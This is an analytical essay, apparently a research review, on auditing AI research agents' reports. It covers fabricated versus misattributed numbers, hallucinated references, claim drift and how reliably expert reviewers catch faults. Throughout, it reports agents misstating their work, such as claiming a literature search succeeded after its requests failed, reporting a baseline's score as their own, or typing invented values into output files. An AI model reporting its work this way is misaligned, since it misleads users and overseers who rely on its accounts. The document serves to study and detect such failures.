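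The control doesn't show whether physicians can detect a false claim, because a physician who believed everything that sounded medically familiar would also have scored the ratio high for validity and low for added value. To test detection, Kim and colleagues would have needed to include an association they knew to be false, such as one from shuffled data, with a convincing explanation.

The ratio isn't circular either, because HOMA-IR is calculated only from glucose and insulin. CoDaS rejected the ratio as redundant but kept HDL cholesterol as a candidate, even though doctors measure HDL just as routinely.

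One physician rated irregular sleep 1 because the depression questionnaire includes a sleep item, so the association could be partly circular. It can be genuine, as the other eleven physicians thought, and still consist partly of sleep predicting sleep. The average rating of 4.17 hides this objection, which deserves attention however few physicians raised it because anyone can verify it by reading the questionnaire.

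### Familiar claims get more credit

The ratings also suggest that physicians trust a familiar idea with weak evidence more than an unfamiliar one with stronger evidence.

| Association | Correlation | CoDaS checks passed | Validity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular time of falling asleep and depression | 0.126 | 4 of 11 | 3.83 |
| Variation in red blood cell size and insulin resistance | 0.281 | 11 of 11 | 2.92 |

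The physicians saw the size of each effect but may not have seen how many checks it passed. Their preference is also partly reasonable, because many earlier studies link irregular sleep to depression, and a weak new result with that support can deserve more trust than a stronger one without it. Red cell size also varies more in people with anaemia and chronic illness, which makes this variation a poor specific marker of insulin resistance. But the question was whether the association was genuine, and in these data the evidence for the red cell association was much better.

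Kim and colleagues report that the physicians' validity ratings rose with the confidence label CoDaS had given each association, and present this as support for CoDaS's ranking. The labels run from "emerging" to "established" and mostly describe how much prior research supports a claim, so the agreement may show only that CoDaS and the physicians both rate known associations higher. Kim and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the established candidates include measurements that doctors see every day.

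### Who decides what is established?

The physicians also classified the published evidence for each association, on a scale from strongly supportive to contradicted. They agreed only slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of 0.16. If two physicians would choose the same category 30% of the time by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.16 means they did so about 41% of the time.

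The figure may exaggerate the disagreement. Fleiss' kappa normally ignores the order of the categories, so two physicians who choose neighbouring ones count as disagreeing completely. The panel also had only one psychiatrist to judge the depression research, and seven minutes leaves little time to search the literature. But the experts who flagged faults in the four systems' reports came from equally mixed backgrounds and also had no common set of papers. If one of them writes that a claim contradicts established knowledge, another may believe that the literature supports it, and without a citation there is no way to tell who is right.

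*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure to label claims about brain scans, such as that the hippocampus is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. Two language models read the same fixed set of published evidence for each claim, and a third settled disagreements. Neuroimaging experts then reviewed and finalised every label. A study counted as evidence only if it matched the claim's population, comparison, type of scan, outcome and direction.

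Excluding the claims the researchers had deliberately made faulty, there were 317 to label. The literature supported 69 and failed to support 27. For the other 221 (70%), no paper provided direct evidence on the exact comparison. An AI model had written many of the questions, which probably raised that share, but brain imaging is a heavily studied field. If experts treated a lack of prior evidence as a contradiction, they would have to flag most of what an AI system proposes there. Even with a fixed set of evidence, all three models agreed on only 44 of the 96 labels.

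Literature support also didn't guarantee that a finding would hold up. Wei and colleagues ran claims through five fixed checks, including one that tested whether the effect appeared again in a separate group of people. Of 51 claims that the literature supported, 30 failed at least one check, and 26 of those failed to replicate. Some of these effects may still be real, since a small sample or a different scanner can hide an effect. Two of the 19 claims that the literature didn't support passed all five checks, including replication. They could be flukes, or the earlier studies could have missed something.

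### Altered data may leave nothing to notice

Reviewers can spot a strange claim and question it, but Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, worries more about data that an AI system has changed slightly. Omics research measures thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once. Burger argues that experts can't easily tell a slightly hallucinated set of these measurements from one that is odd but realistic.

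A predictive model returns the most likely value, while a generative model draws from the whole range of possible values, including unusual ones. The probability of a value falls gradually as it moves away from the average, so no clear line separates the unusual from the impossible. People notice a hand with six fingers because they know hands well, but few know stained tissue samples as well, let alone the levels of thousands of proteins.

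In an interview for *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026), Burger said that the usual problem is an AI system distorting real data somewhere in a long chain of processing, rather than scientists having to tell an invented discovery from a genuine one. Burger said scientists would struggle to notice the distortion unless they understood in depth how the system had worked.

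Burger argues this but doesn't measure how often experts miss such changes. One example is the correlation that Kosmos apparently produced by mixing up values from different mice. It was biologically possible, and the evaluator discovered the problem only by redoing the analysis. Changes that strengthen a familiar result would be even harder to catch. The twelve physicians gave HDL cholesterol a validity rating of 4.75, and they would probably have rated it about the same if a processing error had doubled its correlation.

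Burger proposes using AI output only where an undetected hallucination can't lead to a false discovery. If a system suggests a drug candidate that a laboratory then tests, a hallucination wastes time and money, much as a mistaken hunch would. But if the system's output replaces measurements, any hallucination in it becomes part of the evidence.

Burger also considers AI-generated comparison data, such as artificial healthy patients, fairly safe, because hallucinations should make the data more varied, which would hide real effects rather than create false ones. But if the errors made the artificial patients too similar to one another, ordinary patients would look abnormal beside them, and false discoveries would increase.

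### Two opposite mistakes

A language model can supply a mechanism for almost any result, so a reviewer who accepts every claim that has one will let noise through. Stricter review catches more of this noise but also rejects more real discoveries, especially if the reviewer flags everything unfamiliar.

Whether it is worse to wrongly reject a claim or to wrongly accept it depends on how people will use the claim. If a report proposes red cell variation as something to test in another group of people, wrongly rejecting the idea could mean missing a useful lead, while wrongly accepting it would lead to one more study. If the report recommends red cell variation for diagnosing patients, wrongly accepting it could harm them. Burger told Öz that a hallucination might even lead to a discovery, as laboratory accidents sometimes have. That possibility makes strange ideas worth testing, but it doesn't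 justify reporting them as findings.

A reviewer can reduce both mistakes by writing a justification that others can check. The reviewer should first state which of the four objections applies. For a conflict with a measurement, the reviewer should cite the measurement and its size, and for a broken mechanism, name the step that can't happen. For circularity, the reviewer only needs to give the definition of the outcome. If the objection is that no evidence exists, the reviewer should describe the search and ask for a test or more cautious wording, without calling the claim a contradiction.

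The citation also has to match the claim. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* warns that AI-assisted interpretations may apply observations from one organism to another, and recommends checking each claim against the organism, the sequence evidence, the database release and the method behind it. Reviewers can make the same mistake, for example by using a paper about salt in the diet to support or refute a claim about sodium in the blood.

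By this standard, the sodium flag could have read: "The report ranks sodium and chloride highest. In the study that collected these data, their correlations with insulin resistance were below 0.1, compared with 0.40 for triglycerides. The ranking probably comes from a model that predicts worse than chance." Others could check each statement. If someone repaired the model and sodium still ranked highest, the reviewer would have good reason to withdraw the flag.

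## How can a fabricated result be told from a mistaken one?

Reviewers can often tell that a result is wrong but not how it went wrong. The ranking that put sodium among the top markers of insulin resistance probably came from a broken model, but it would look the same if Data Science Agent had made it up. *Beyond fabrication*, the study that distinguished misattribution from fabrication, describes a similar problem with a single number. In one paper, an AI agent reported an error of 0.045 for its new method. The agent had calculated that number as the standard deviation of a different run, but an invented 0.045 would have looked the same in the paper.

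The difference matters because someone can look up the correct counterpart of a misattributed number, and may find that the report's conclusion still holds. There is no correct number to look up if the experiment never took place.

Occasionally a reader can spot a false claim from the report alone. One reviewer in the CoDaS study complained that Biomni's manuscripts "claim strong biomarker candidates while simultaneously printing that those candidates are non-existent". But even when a report announces strong biomarkers beside an empty table, a reader can't tell whether the system lost its results or never had any.

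### Why intent is a poor guide

When a human researcher reports a false result, investigators have to ask what the researcher knew. In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service supports, including work for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its current rules (ORI, 2025) cover allegations that institutions receive from January 2026 onwards. They define fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification includes changing or omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research.

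Honest error is not misconduct under these rules. To find misconduct, an institution has to show it is more likely than not that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Judging someone's state of mind is hard. ORI's *Guidance Documents* include one from May 2026 on how to do it, and ORI also has a *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025).

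The rules apply to people, not AI systems, so the question is what the system's user did. Under the National Science Foundation's policy, quoted in Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, researchers can commit misconduct through AI tools. ORI's definition of recklessness, "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, may matter most here. A researcher who publishes an AI-generated report without checking it could arguably meet that definition, since the risk is well known, but one who checked carefully and missed an invented number probably wouldn't. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, warns that AI may increase unintentional fabrication, which rules about intent handle badly.

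An audit of an AI-generated report doesn't have to establish intent, only whether the result, source or piece of work existed. The code, logs and output files are better evidence than the system's explanation of why it wrote a number, because a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

The misconduct rules treat missing records as evidence against a researcher who knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegation, or who claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. A record that nobody can find is weaker evidence. The same caution suits AI audits, because an agent may calculate a number and never save it.

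### Where 53 unsupported numbers came from

The best evidence on how often AI agents misattribute numbers comes from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. An AI judge checked the 135 submissions for integrity, and only 21 passed. Three agents wrote all 21, and one of the three, an OpenAI agent, wrote 11.

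The other 114 did not necessarily contain invented results, because a submission failed if it missed any one of the roughly 18 criteria the judge applied to it. Overall, the agents failed 20% of the criteria. They failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper described the code accurately and 38% of those on whether its numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those for hard-coded values. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the log recorded 320, or ten repeat runs when there had been nine.

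To find out where the numbers came from, the researchers behind *Beyond fabrication* took 18 of the submissions and labelled 256 numbers by hand. (One submission turned out to contain no numbers of the kind they were checking.)

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, measure, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
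| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Leaving out the last group, 158 of 211 numbers were traceable and 53 were unsupported. Of those 53, 47 came from the wrong source. The researchers describe six recurring patterns:

| What went wrong | What the paper reported | Where the number occurred |
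|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| Wrong model | A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the baseline it was meant to beat |
| Wrong summary | An average over three runs | The result of one run, or a different kind of error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | A different arm of the experiment |
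| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 | A timer that had recorded 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

Some of these errors are more serious than others. Reporting one run as an average of three may barely change the number, though it hides how much the runs varied. If the score reported for a new method belongs to the baseline, the paper may have no evidence that the method works.

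Of the six numbers that the annotators couldn't find, some were quotations from earlier papers, some were probably calculations that the agent made while writing and never saved, and others had no apparent source. The researchers didn't classify any of the six as fabricated, because they couldn't establish that from the files alone.

Wrong-source numbers made up 89% of the unsupported numbers in the sample. But the researchers had deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already matched to a file, so they weighted each number by how many similar ones it represented. If a paper had 100 numbers that the checker couldn't confirm and the researchers sampled ten of them, each counted as ten. This weighting lowered the share to 81%. Both figures are rough, since even before weighting, a sample of 53 is compatible with a true share of about 77% to 95%.

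The simplest way to test a number is to search the agent's files for it. This test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. Misattributed numbers almost always pass because they exist in the files, and the same value can appear there many times. The value 0.1000, for example, appeared 24 times. CoDaS's comparison of its draft with the Fact Sheet would have the same weakness if the program checks only whether each number appears on the sheet.

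### How firm is the split?

The "wrong source" label is also uncertain, because the files contain so many entries that an invented number will often match one by chance. The researchers tested this by changing the papers' numbers slightly, for example from 0.4583 to 0.4590, and 88% of these deliberately wrong values matched an entry somewhere. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented and had matched at the same rate, about 47 would have turned up in the files, which is the same as the number labeled "wrong source".

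The agents may not have invented these numbers. The file search found matches for 50 of the 53, but the annotators labelled at least three of those "not found", so they evidently dismissed some chance matches. An invented score for a new method would also be unlikely to match the baseline's score on the same measure. The timer and the configuration setting, however, could each easily match an invented number by chance. According to the researchers, only a few numbers matched unrelated lines like the timer. The patterns are therefore better evidence of misattribution than the split of 47 to 6.

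The study also couldn't capture some kinds of fabrication. It covered only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and left out whole numbers because most are counts or years. It would therefore have missed an invented claim of "ten repeat runs" or "400 rounds of training". Yet the benchmark's developers blamed most of the 114 failures on claims of work that was never done or numbers that contradicted the records.

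A number also counted as traceable if it appeared in a result file, however it got there, so an agent that typed invented values into its output files, as some did in *PRBench*, would have passed. This probably didn't happen often, because the judge rarely found hard-coded values in these submissions, but it could be common elsewhere. MLR-Bench, an earlier test of research agents, reported "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of the cases its developers inspected, though that phrase includes failures other than invention.

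The two annotators belonged to the research team. After one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules, they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". Some of the 158 traceable numbers may therefore be misattributed too.

### When there is no record

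Claims without a record can still be true, and a second audit measured how often they are. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a research system called XCIENTIST, which keeps the links between its sources, code and conclusions. They compared its records with those of three other systems on three computing tasks. For each main claim, they asked whichever of these questions applied:

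- Does the cited source support what the system attributes to it?
- Did the code carry out the method that the system describes?
- Do the completed experiments support the conclusion?

They marked each answer as supported, mismatched or unverifiable, and called an uncorrected mismatch "claim drift". In one run by the AI-Scientist-v2 system, for instance, the agent proposed adding a component to an existing model, but its code replaced the model. A score from that code may be genuine, but it isn't evidence about the proposed addition. Openly changing the plan doesn't count as drift, as long as the system updates its claims to match.

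Wang and colleagues' main measure combines mismatched and unverifiable answers. Across the three comparison systems, these made up 186 of 344 answers, or 54%. They also published the two counts separately. Only 14 answers were confirmed mismatches, and the other 172 lacked enough evidence for a verdict. An AI model with web access then searched more widely for evidence on those 172 answers. It found support for 113 and mismatches in 34, and left 25 unresolved.

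| | First check | After the wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 158 | 271 |
| Mismatched | 14 | 48 |
| Unverifiable | 172 | 25 |
| Total | 344 | 344 |

(The right-hand column combines the new verdicts with those from the first check that the search didn't revisit.)

Rejecting every claim that the first check couldn't settle would have meant rejecting more than half of the answers. After the wider search, 14% of the answers were mismatched and 7% remained unresolved. A missing record was still a warning sign, since 23% of the claims that needed the wider search and got a verdict were mismatched, compared with 8% of those the first check settled.

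Even some of those 34 mismatches may be wrong. Human reviewers rechecked 20 selected verdicts and changed six, all to "supported". In five cases, they recovered run records that the automated check hadn't used. In the sixth, they decided the system had described the literature fairly. The 20 were not a random sample, so this doesn't give an error rate for the rest.

In the first check, XCIENTIST had three mismatches and 26 unverifiable answers out of 362. Its developers ran the audit, and each system made different claims, so the comparison isn't a neutral test of accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that XCIENTIST's advantage came mostly from having fewer unverifiable claims. Better records can make a system's claims easier to check without making them more accurate.

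### The disputed flags in the CoDaS study

In the CoDaS study, a reviewer complained that Biomni reported a successful literature search after its database requests had failed. This kind of complaint can be settled by checking the system's logs. The reviewer probably had no logs, but may have seen error messages in the report itself.

To confirm the flag, an auditor would need to check that every request failed, including any retries, and that Biomni didn't obtain the papers in some other way. If both are true, the report describes a successful search that never happened, which is fabrication whatever caused it. Looking up the references might not reveal this, because a language model can produce many genuine references from its training data. Every paper in the list could exist even though the search failed.

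Two of the three flags on CoDaS were for the faulty confidence interval and the incorrect citations. Kim and colleagues attributed both to "isolated reporting errors" after a "manual inspection", but they don't say who did the inspection, which files that person opened, or what would have led to a different conclusion.

To check the confidence interval, the inspector could have searched CoDaS's output for both numbers. If they came from different samples, they were real but CoDaS combined them wrongly, which would be misattribution and could fairly be called a "reporting error." If the interval appeared nowhere in the output, its origin would be unknown.

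The inspector could have compared the reference list with the papers that CoDaS retrieved to distinguish clerical errors, such as the wrong year for a real paper, from invented sources. Kim and colleagues concluded that the flags didn't reflect "systematic data fabrication", but that wording doesn't rule out an invented reference, which can appear in a report whose data are all genuine.

"Isolated" is a stronger claim than "reporting error". Tracing one faulty interval can show how the fault arose, but to show that it was isolated, the inspector would also have had to check the other intervals in CoDaS's reports. Kim and colleagues may have done this, but they don't mention it.

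Kim and colleagues don't seem to have inspected the 51 flags on the other systems, and they summarise some of those on Biomni and Data Science Agent as "fabricated images, invented data, and false claims of successful execution". Some of those descriptions may be accurate, but data that look invented could be real data from the wrong run, and a figure that looks hallucinated could be a bad plot of real results. They ran all four systems, so they could presumably have opened the other systems' files as well.

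The inspection left all three CoDaS flags in the published count, but it changed how the flags come across, because CoDaS's faults are explained as slips while the rivals' faults are left as the reviewers described them. A fairer check would give all 54 flags to someone outside the team, along with each system's files but not its name. Outsiders can't easily do this now, because the code is available only on request, with company restrictions, and the data on the largest group of participants are private.

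### Invented references and garbled ones

References are easier to check than results, because the evidence is usually public. A garbled reference normally leads to one real paper whose authors, journal and subject match, even if the year or a few words of the title are wrong. The details of an invented reference lead to no paper, or to several unrelated ones.

A well-known author's name is weak evidence that a paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the real researchers named in hallucinated references had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references.

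Judging references individually becomes impractical with millions of them, and many that seem not to exist are real but badly formatted or missing from databases. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by using the period before language models as a baseline. They worked through 111 million references in four archives as follows:

1. They searched for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references.
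2. They used a language model to remove sources that weren't academic, such as news articles, and to correct titles that their software had read wrongly. Another search then left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked for the rest on Google Scholar.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use, which had been fairly stable until late 2022.
5. They treated the increase as the share of hallucinated references.

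By August 2025, this excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, and 0.21% in bioRxiv, which holds biology preprints. It reached 1.91% in SSRN, an archive used mostly by social scientists. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

This method estimates the total number of hallucinated references without identifying which ones they are. Suppose that 0.5% of references in an archive were unmatched before language models and 0.77% are now. The excess is 0.27 percentage points, so about 35% of today's unmatched references (0.27 ÷ 0.77) would be hallucinated, and calling any one of them hallucinated would be wrong about two times in three.

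The method assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed equally common. If databases had become slower to list new papers after 2022, for example, the delay would look like hallucination. The estimate may also be too low, for two reasons. Zhao and colleagues checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. They also accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors had copied it.

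Studies that count individual references arrive at much lower figures. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports that an audit in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz and colleagues found just over 4,000 fabricated references among 97 million in PubMed Central. In 2025, one paper in 458 had at least one fabricated reference. Zhao and colleagues, using a baseline method, estimated that the share of papers with a hallucinated reference rose by at least 2 percentage points in every archive, or about one paper in 50. The two teams probably counted different things, since a strict audit leaves out doubtful cases and the baseline method includes them in its estimate.

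Topaz began the audit after a journal questioned a reference in one of his own papers. He had used an AI tool to polish the manuscript, and without his knowledge it had inserted a source that didn't exist.

US misconduct rules may not treat such a reference as fabrication, because their definition covers only data and results. But an invented citation may count as fabrication when the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review, according to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, the consultancy Ankura's summary of ORI's August 2026 guidance on AI. NIH (2026) also names hallucinated references among its concerns about misconduct. Auditors can avoid this legal question by recording only that the source doesn't exist.

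With one report, an expert should look up each unmatched reference. The normal rate of unmatched references still helps in judging how suspicious the whole list is. If 1.5% of references normally fail to match, a list of 40 would contain at least one unmatched reference about 45% of the time, so a single failure is unremarkable. It would contain three or more only about 2% of the time, so three failures would be a good reason to check the whole list by hand.

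### A procedure for doubtful claims

An auditor with access to the system's files can handle results, methods and references in the same way. Before searching, the auditor should write down what record ought to exist if the claim is true. For a correlation, that is an output file with the right variables, participants and statistic. For a literature search, it is a log of successful requests, and for a reference, it is the paper itself. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to accept a chance match. The search then has four possible outcomes:

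| What the auditor finds | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A record that matches the claim | Supported by the record | Check that the code calculated the value and didn't just write it into the file |
| The same value, but only for something else | Probably misattributed | Find the correct value and see whether the conclusion changes |
| A record that contradicts the claim | Contradicted | Quote the record, and call the claim fabricated only if the result, source or work never existed |
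| No record | Unverifiable | Search more widely, then rerun the code if possible |

A match rules out a copying error but doesn't make the claim true, because the saved result can itself be wrong.

If a reported value appears only as a measurement of something else, the auditor should consider how specific the match is. A reported score of 0.9992 that matches the baseline's score on the same measure is good evidence of misattribution. A reported 1.57 that matches only a timer reading is hardly evidence of anything, so "unverifiable" would be the safer verdict.

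A contradicted claim is wrong however it arose, but the cause can remain unclear. If a report describes ten runs and the log shows nine, one of the runs never existed, which technically fits the definition of fabrication. But the agent may have planned ten runs, lost one to a crash and copied the number from its plan. The auditor can record the discrepancy without choosing between these explanations.

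A missing record is stronger evidence of fabrication when the system reliably saves its work. Suppose that 10% of the numbers a system reports are invented and that these never have a matching record. If the system saves 99% of its real results, a number with no record has a 92% chance of being invented. If it saves only half of them, the chance is 18%. An auditor can estimate how reliably the system saves real results by checking how many numbers that nobody doubts have a record.

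Rerunning the saved code can also help. If the missing value reappears, the system probably calculated it and didn't save it. If a different value appears, the original could still be genuine, because many analyses involve random choices that change the result slightly each time. The auditor can repeat the run several times to see how much the result varies. The saved code doesn't support a reported value far outside that range, but an earlier version of the code that the system overwrote could have produced it.

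## How far do experts agree, and how much do they miss?

Auditors check a claim against the system's files only if someone doubts it. A second expert might not doubt the same claims, and there may be faults that no reader notices. In the CoDaS study, Kim and colleagues measured how closely reviewers agreed on quality scores, but not how closely they agreed on what to flag or how many faults they missed.

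### Agreement on scores

Suppose two reviewers score three reports from 1 to 5:

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Reviewer B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

They put the reports in the same order, but B always scores two points lower. Whether this counts as agreement depends on the measure.

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much reviewers disagree about the same report with how much randomly paired scores would disagree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the version for ordinary numbers, the disagreement between two scores is the square of their difference. A and B differ by 2 on every report, so their average disagreement is 4. Two scores picked at random from the six also have an average squared difference of 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4 = 0. (The version for ordered categories, which Kim and colleagues used,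 gives −0.05.)

The averaged intraclass correlation, or ICC(3,k), measures how consistently the average score of k reviewers separates the reports, leaving out differences in the reviewers' overall strictness. A and B gave identical scores apart from B's strictness, so their ICC(3,k) is 1.

In the 21 sessions in which reviewers read reports from three systems, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.443 overall, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends as a minimum even for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.579 for how well the reports acknowledged their limitations, 0.372 for biological plausibility and 0.349 for reproducibility. The averaged correlation was much higher, at 0.888, which Kim and colleagues call excellent. Alpha was also lower than the averaged correlation for the twelve physicians who rated CoDaS's biomarkers, with alphas of 0.34 to 0.53 and averaged correlations of 0.87 to 0.95.

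Kim and colleagues explain the gap much as in the example, saying that people used the scale differently but agreed on which items were better. But their figures for the physicians suggest another explanation.

| Question | Alpha | ICC for one physician | ICC for the average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Validity | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Added value | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
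| Confidence to act | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

The correlation for one physician is also unaffected by differences in strictness, but it is only slightly higher than alpha. Most of the gap comes from averaging twelve people's scores, which cancels out much of their disagreement. If one person's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k people's scores has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For validity, averaging twelve people raises the reliability from 0.47 to 0.91.

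Kim and colleagues don't give the single-reviewer correlation for the people who read the reports, but averaging could explain the whole gap there too. The average of ten reviewers with a reliability of 0.443 each would have a reliability of 0.888, so a panel's average can be reliable even when each member's score is a poor guide.

Agreement was also easier because the systems differed so much. CoDaS averaged 3.74 across the seven scores, Data Science Agent 2.12 and Biomni 1.63. The same reviewers might have agreed much less about three reports from CoDaS. Even with these differences, they ranked CoDaS first in only 9 of the 13 sessions that compared all four systems.

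### Did reviewers agree on the flags?

All these figures concern scores. Kim and colleagues report no measure of agreement for the flags, and the high averaged correlation can't substitute for one. For flags, the reliability of a single reviewer matters more than that of a panel's average, because a flag is usually one person's judgement about one passage.

The published comments suggest that some reviewers flagged much more than others. In their discussion of the flags, Kim and colleagues quote ten comments. One reviewer, R2, wrote six of them, and three others wrote the rest. R2's comments may have been the most quotable, but if the unpublished comments follow a similar pattern, the flag totals depend heavily on how thorough R2 was.

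The flags on CoDaS also give some evidence of how much reviewers missed. If each system wrote one report per dataset, then four, eight or nine people read the report with the faulty confidence interval, and only one flagged it. The same is true of the incorrect citations. The other readers either missed these faults or thought them too minor to flag.

Percent agreement can overstate how far reviewers agree on flags, because most reports receive no flag in a given category. Suppose two reviewers each flag one of 20 reports for hallucination, but not the same one. They would give the same answer on 18 reports, or 90%, but agree on no hallucinations. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be −0.05.

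A similar problem arose in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), where three experts per paper answered questions about research on a virus and breast cancer. At least two of the three chose the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but alpha was only 0.34. The researchers decided that alpha was too sensitive to single answers and designed their own measures. However, the 92% includes agreement that could arise by chance. At least two of three people always agree on a yes-or-no question, and three people answering a four-option question at random would produce a matching pair 62.5% of the time.

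### Planted errors

Reviewers can agree perfectly and still all miss the same fault. To measure what share of faults reviewers detect, researchers therefore plant known ones.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran the largest such experiment, with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, and reported it in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. They sent each reviewer the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29% to 33%. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it made little difference.

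The reviewers also varied in ability or effort. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later commentary. If everyone had been equally good, luck alone would have produced about 1.4.

An earlier trial by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, summarised in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), gave similar results. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on a median of two weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group that didn't know it was in a study did about as well as the others.

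Reviewers do no better at finding some faults that nobody planted. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial which mentions that 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

The BMJ experiment also suggests caution when comparing flag counts. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than others who read the same papers. More than 60% of them noticed that the randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. The errors may have led them to recommend rejection, but reviewers who already disliked a paper may also have searched it harder. If so, some of the difference between Biomni's 26 flags and CoDaS's three could reflect how hard reviewers looked.

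These experiments used papers originally written by people, so the detection rates may not apply to AI-generated reports. In *Exploring ChatGPT's abilities in medical article writing and peer review*, Kadi and Aslaner (2024) asked experts to review 15 case reports written by an early version of ChatGPT. A third of the reviewers recommended rejection, and the reports had inaccuracies, especially in their references. But Kadi and Aslaner planted no errors, so their study can't show how many the experts missed.

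In the closest test with AI-written reports, by Huang and colleagues, unaided specialists correctly judged 60.8% of claims with known answers. Those specialists had each claim pointed out to them, but a reviewer who reads a whole report has to notice a claim before judging it, which is harder.

The warning about hallucinations may have helped CoDaS's reviewers, but they apparently had no code or logs to check.

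### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Planting errors isn't the only way to estimate how many faults reviewers miss. If two experts read the same report independently, the overlap between their lists provides an estimate. Suppose A finds 12 faults, B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists:

1. B found 6 of A's 12 faults, which suggests that B finds about half of the faults present.
2. B's 10 faults are therefore about half of the total, so the report has about 20.
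3. Together, A and B found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 escaped both of them.

In general, the estimated total is A's count times B's count, divided by the number of faults they share. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. It would be 30 if A and B had shared four faults, and 15 if they had shared eight. The formula cannot be used if they share none.

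The estimate is too low when some faults are easy for everyone to find, because the overlap on those faults makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. Suppose a report has ten obvious faults and 20 subtle ones. Both reviewers find all ten obvious faults, and each finds two different subtle ones. Each has found 12 and they share ten, so the formula gives a total of 14.4. Together they have found 14, so the formula suggests that they missed almost nothing, when they actually missed 16.

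Adding more reviewers doesn't help with errors that none of them can detect. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every AI reviewer. All seven were omissions, which the researchers had created by deleting information from a paper. Comparing the reviewers' lists could not reveal these errors, however much the lists overlapped.

Reviewers with different expertise cause the opposite problem. Suppose a report has ten statistical and ten biological faults. A statistician finds eight of the statistical faults and one biological one, while a physician finds eight of the biological faults and one statistical one. They would probably have only one or two faults in common. With two in common, the formula gives a total of about 40, twice the true number. It would work better with two statisticians for the statistical faults and two physicians for the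 biological ones.

False flags also make the estimate too high, so someone has to remove them before applying the formula. If three of A's 12 flags and two of B's 10 are false, and the six shared flags are genuine, removing the false ones lowers the estimated total from 20 to 12 (9 × 8 ÷ 6).

### False flags

Planted-error experiments provide little evidence of how often experts object to something that is correct. The BMJ trial and the one by Godlee, Gale and Martyn scored reviewers on how many of the planted problems they found, so objecting to correct statements did not lower their scores.

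False flags are a bigger problem when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of a report's 100 statements are wrong. A reviewer who flags 30% of the wrong statements and 3% of the correct ones will flag three wrong statements and about three correct ones. Urging reviewers to be more suspicious could increase both numbers.

### Why reviewers miss different things

A statistician is more likely to notice that 159 tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, while a physician is more likely to know that a depression questionnaire asks about sleep. Yet only one of the twelve physicians in the CoDaS study objected to the overlap between the questionnaire and sleep measures.

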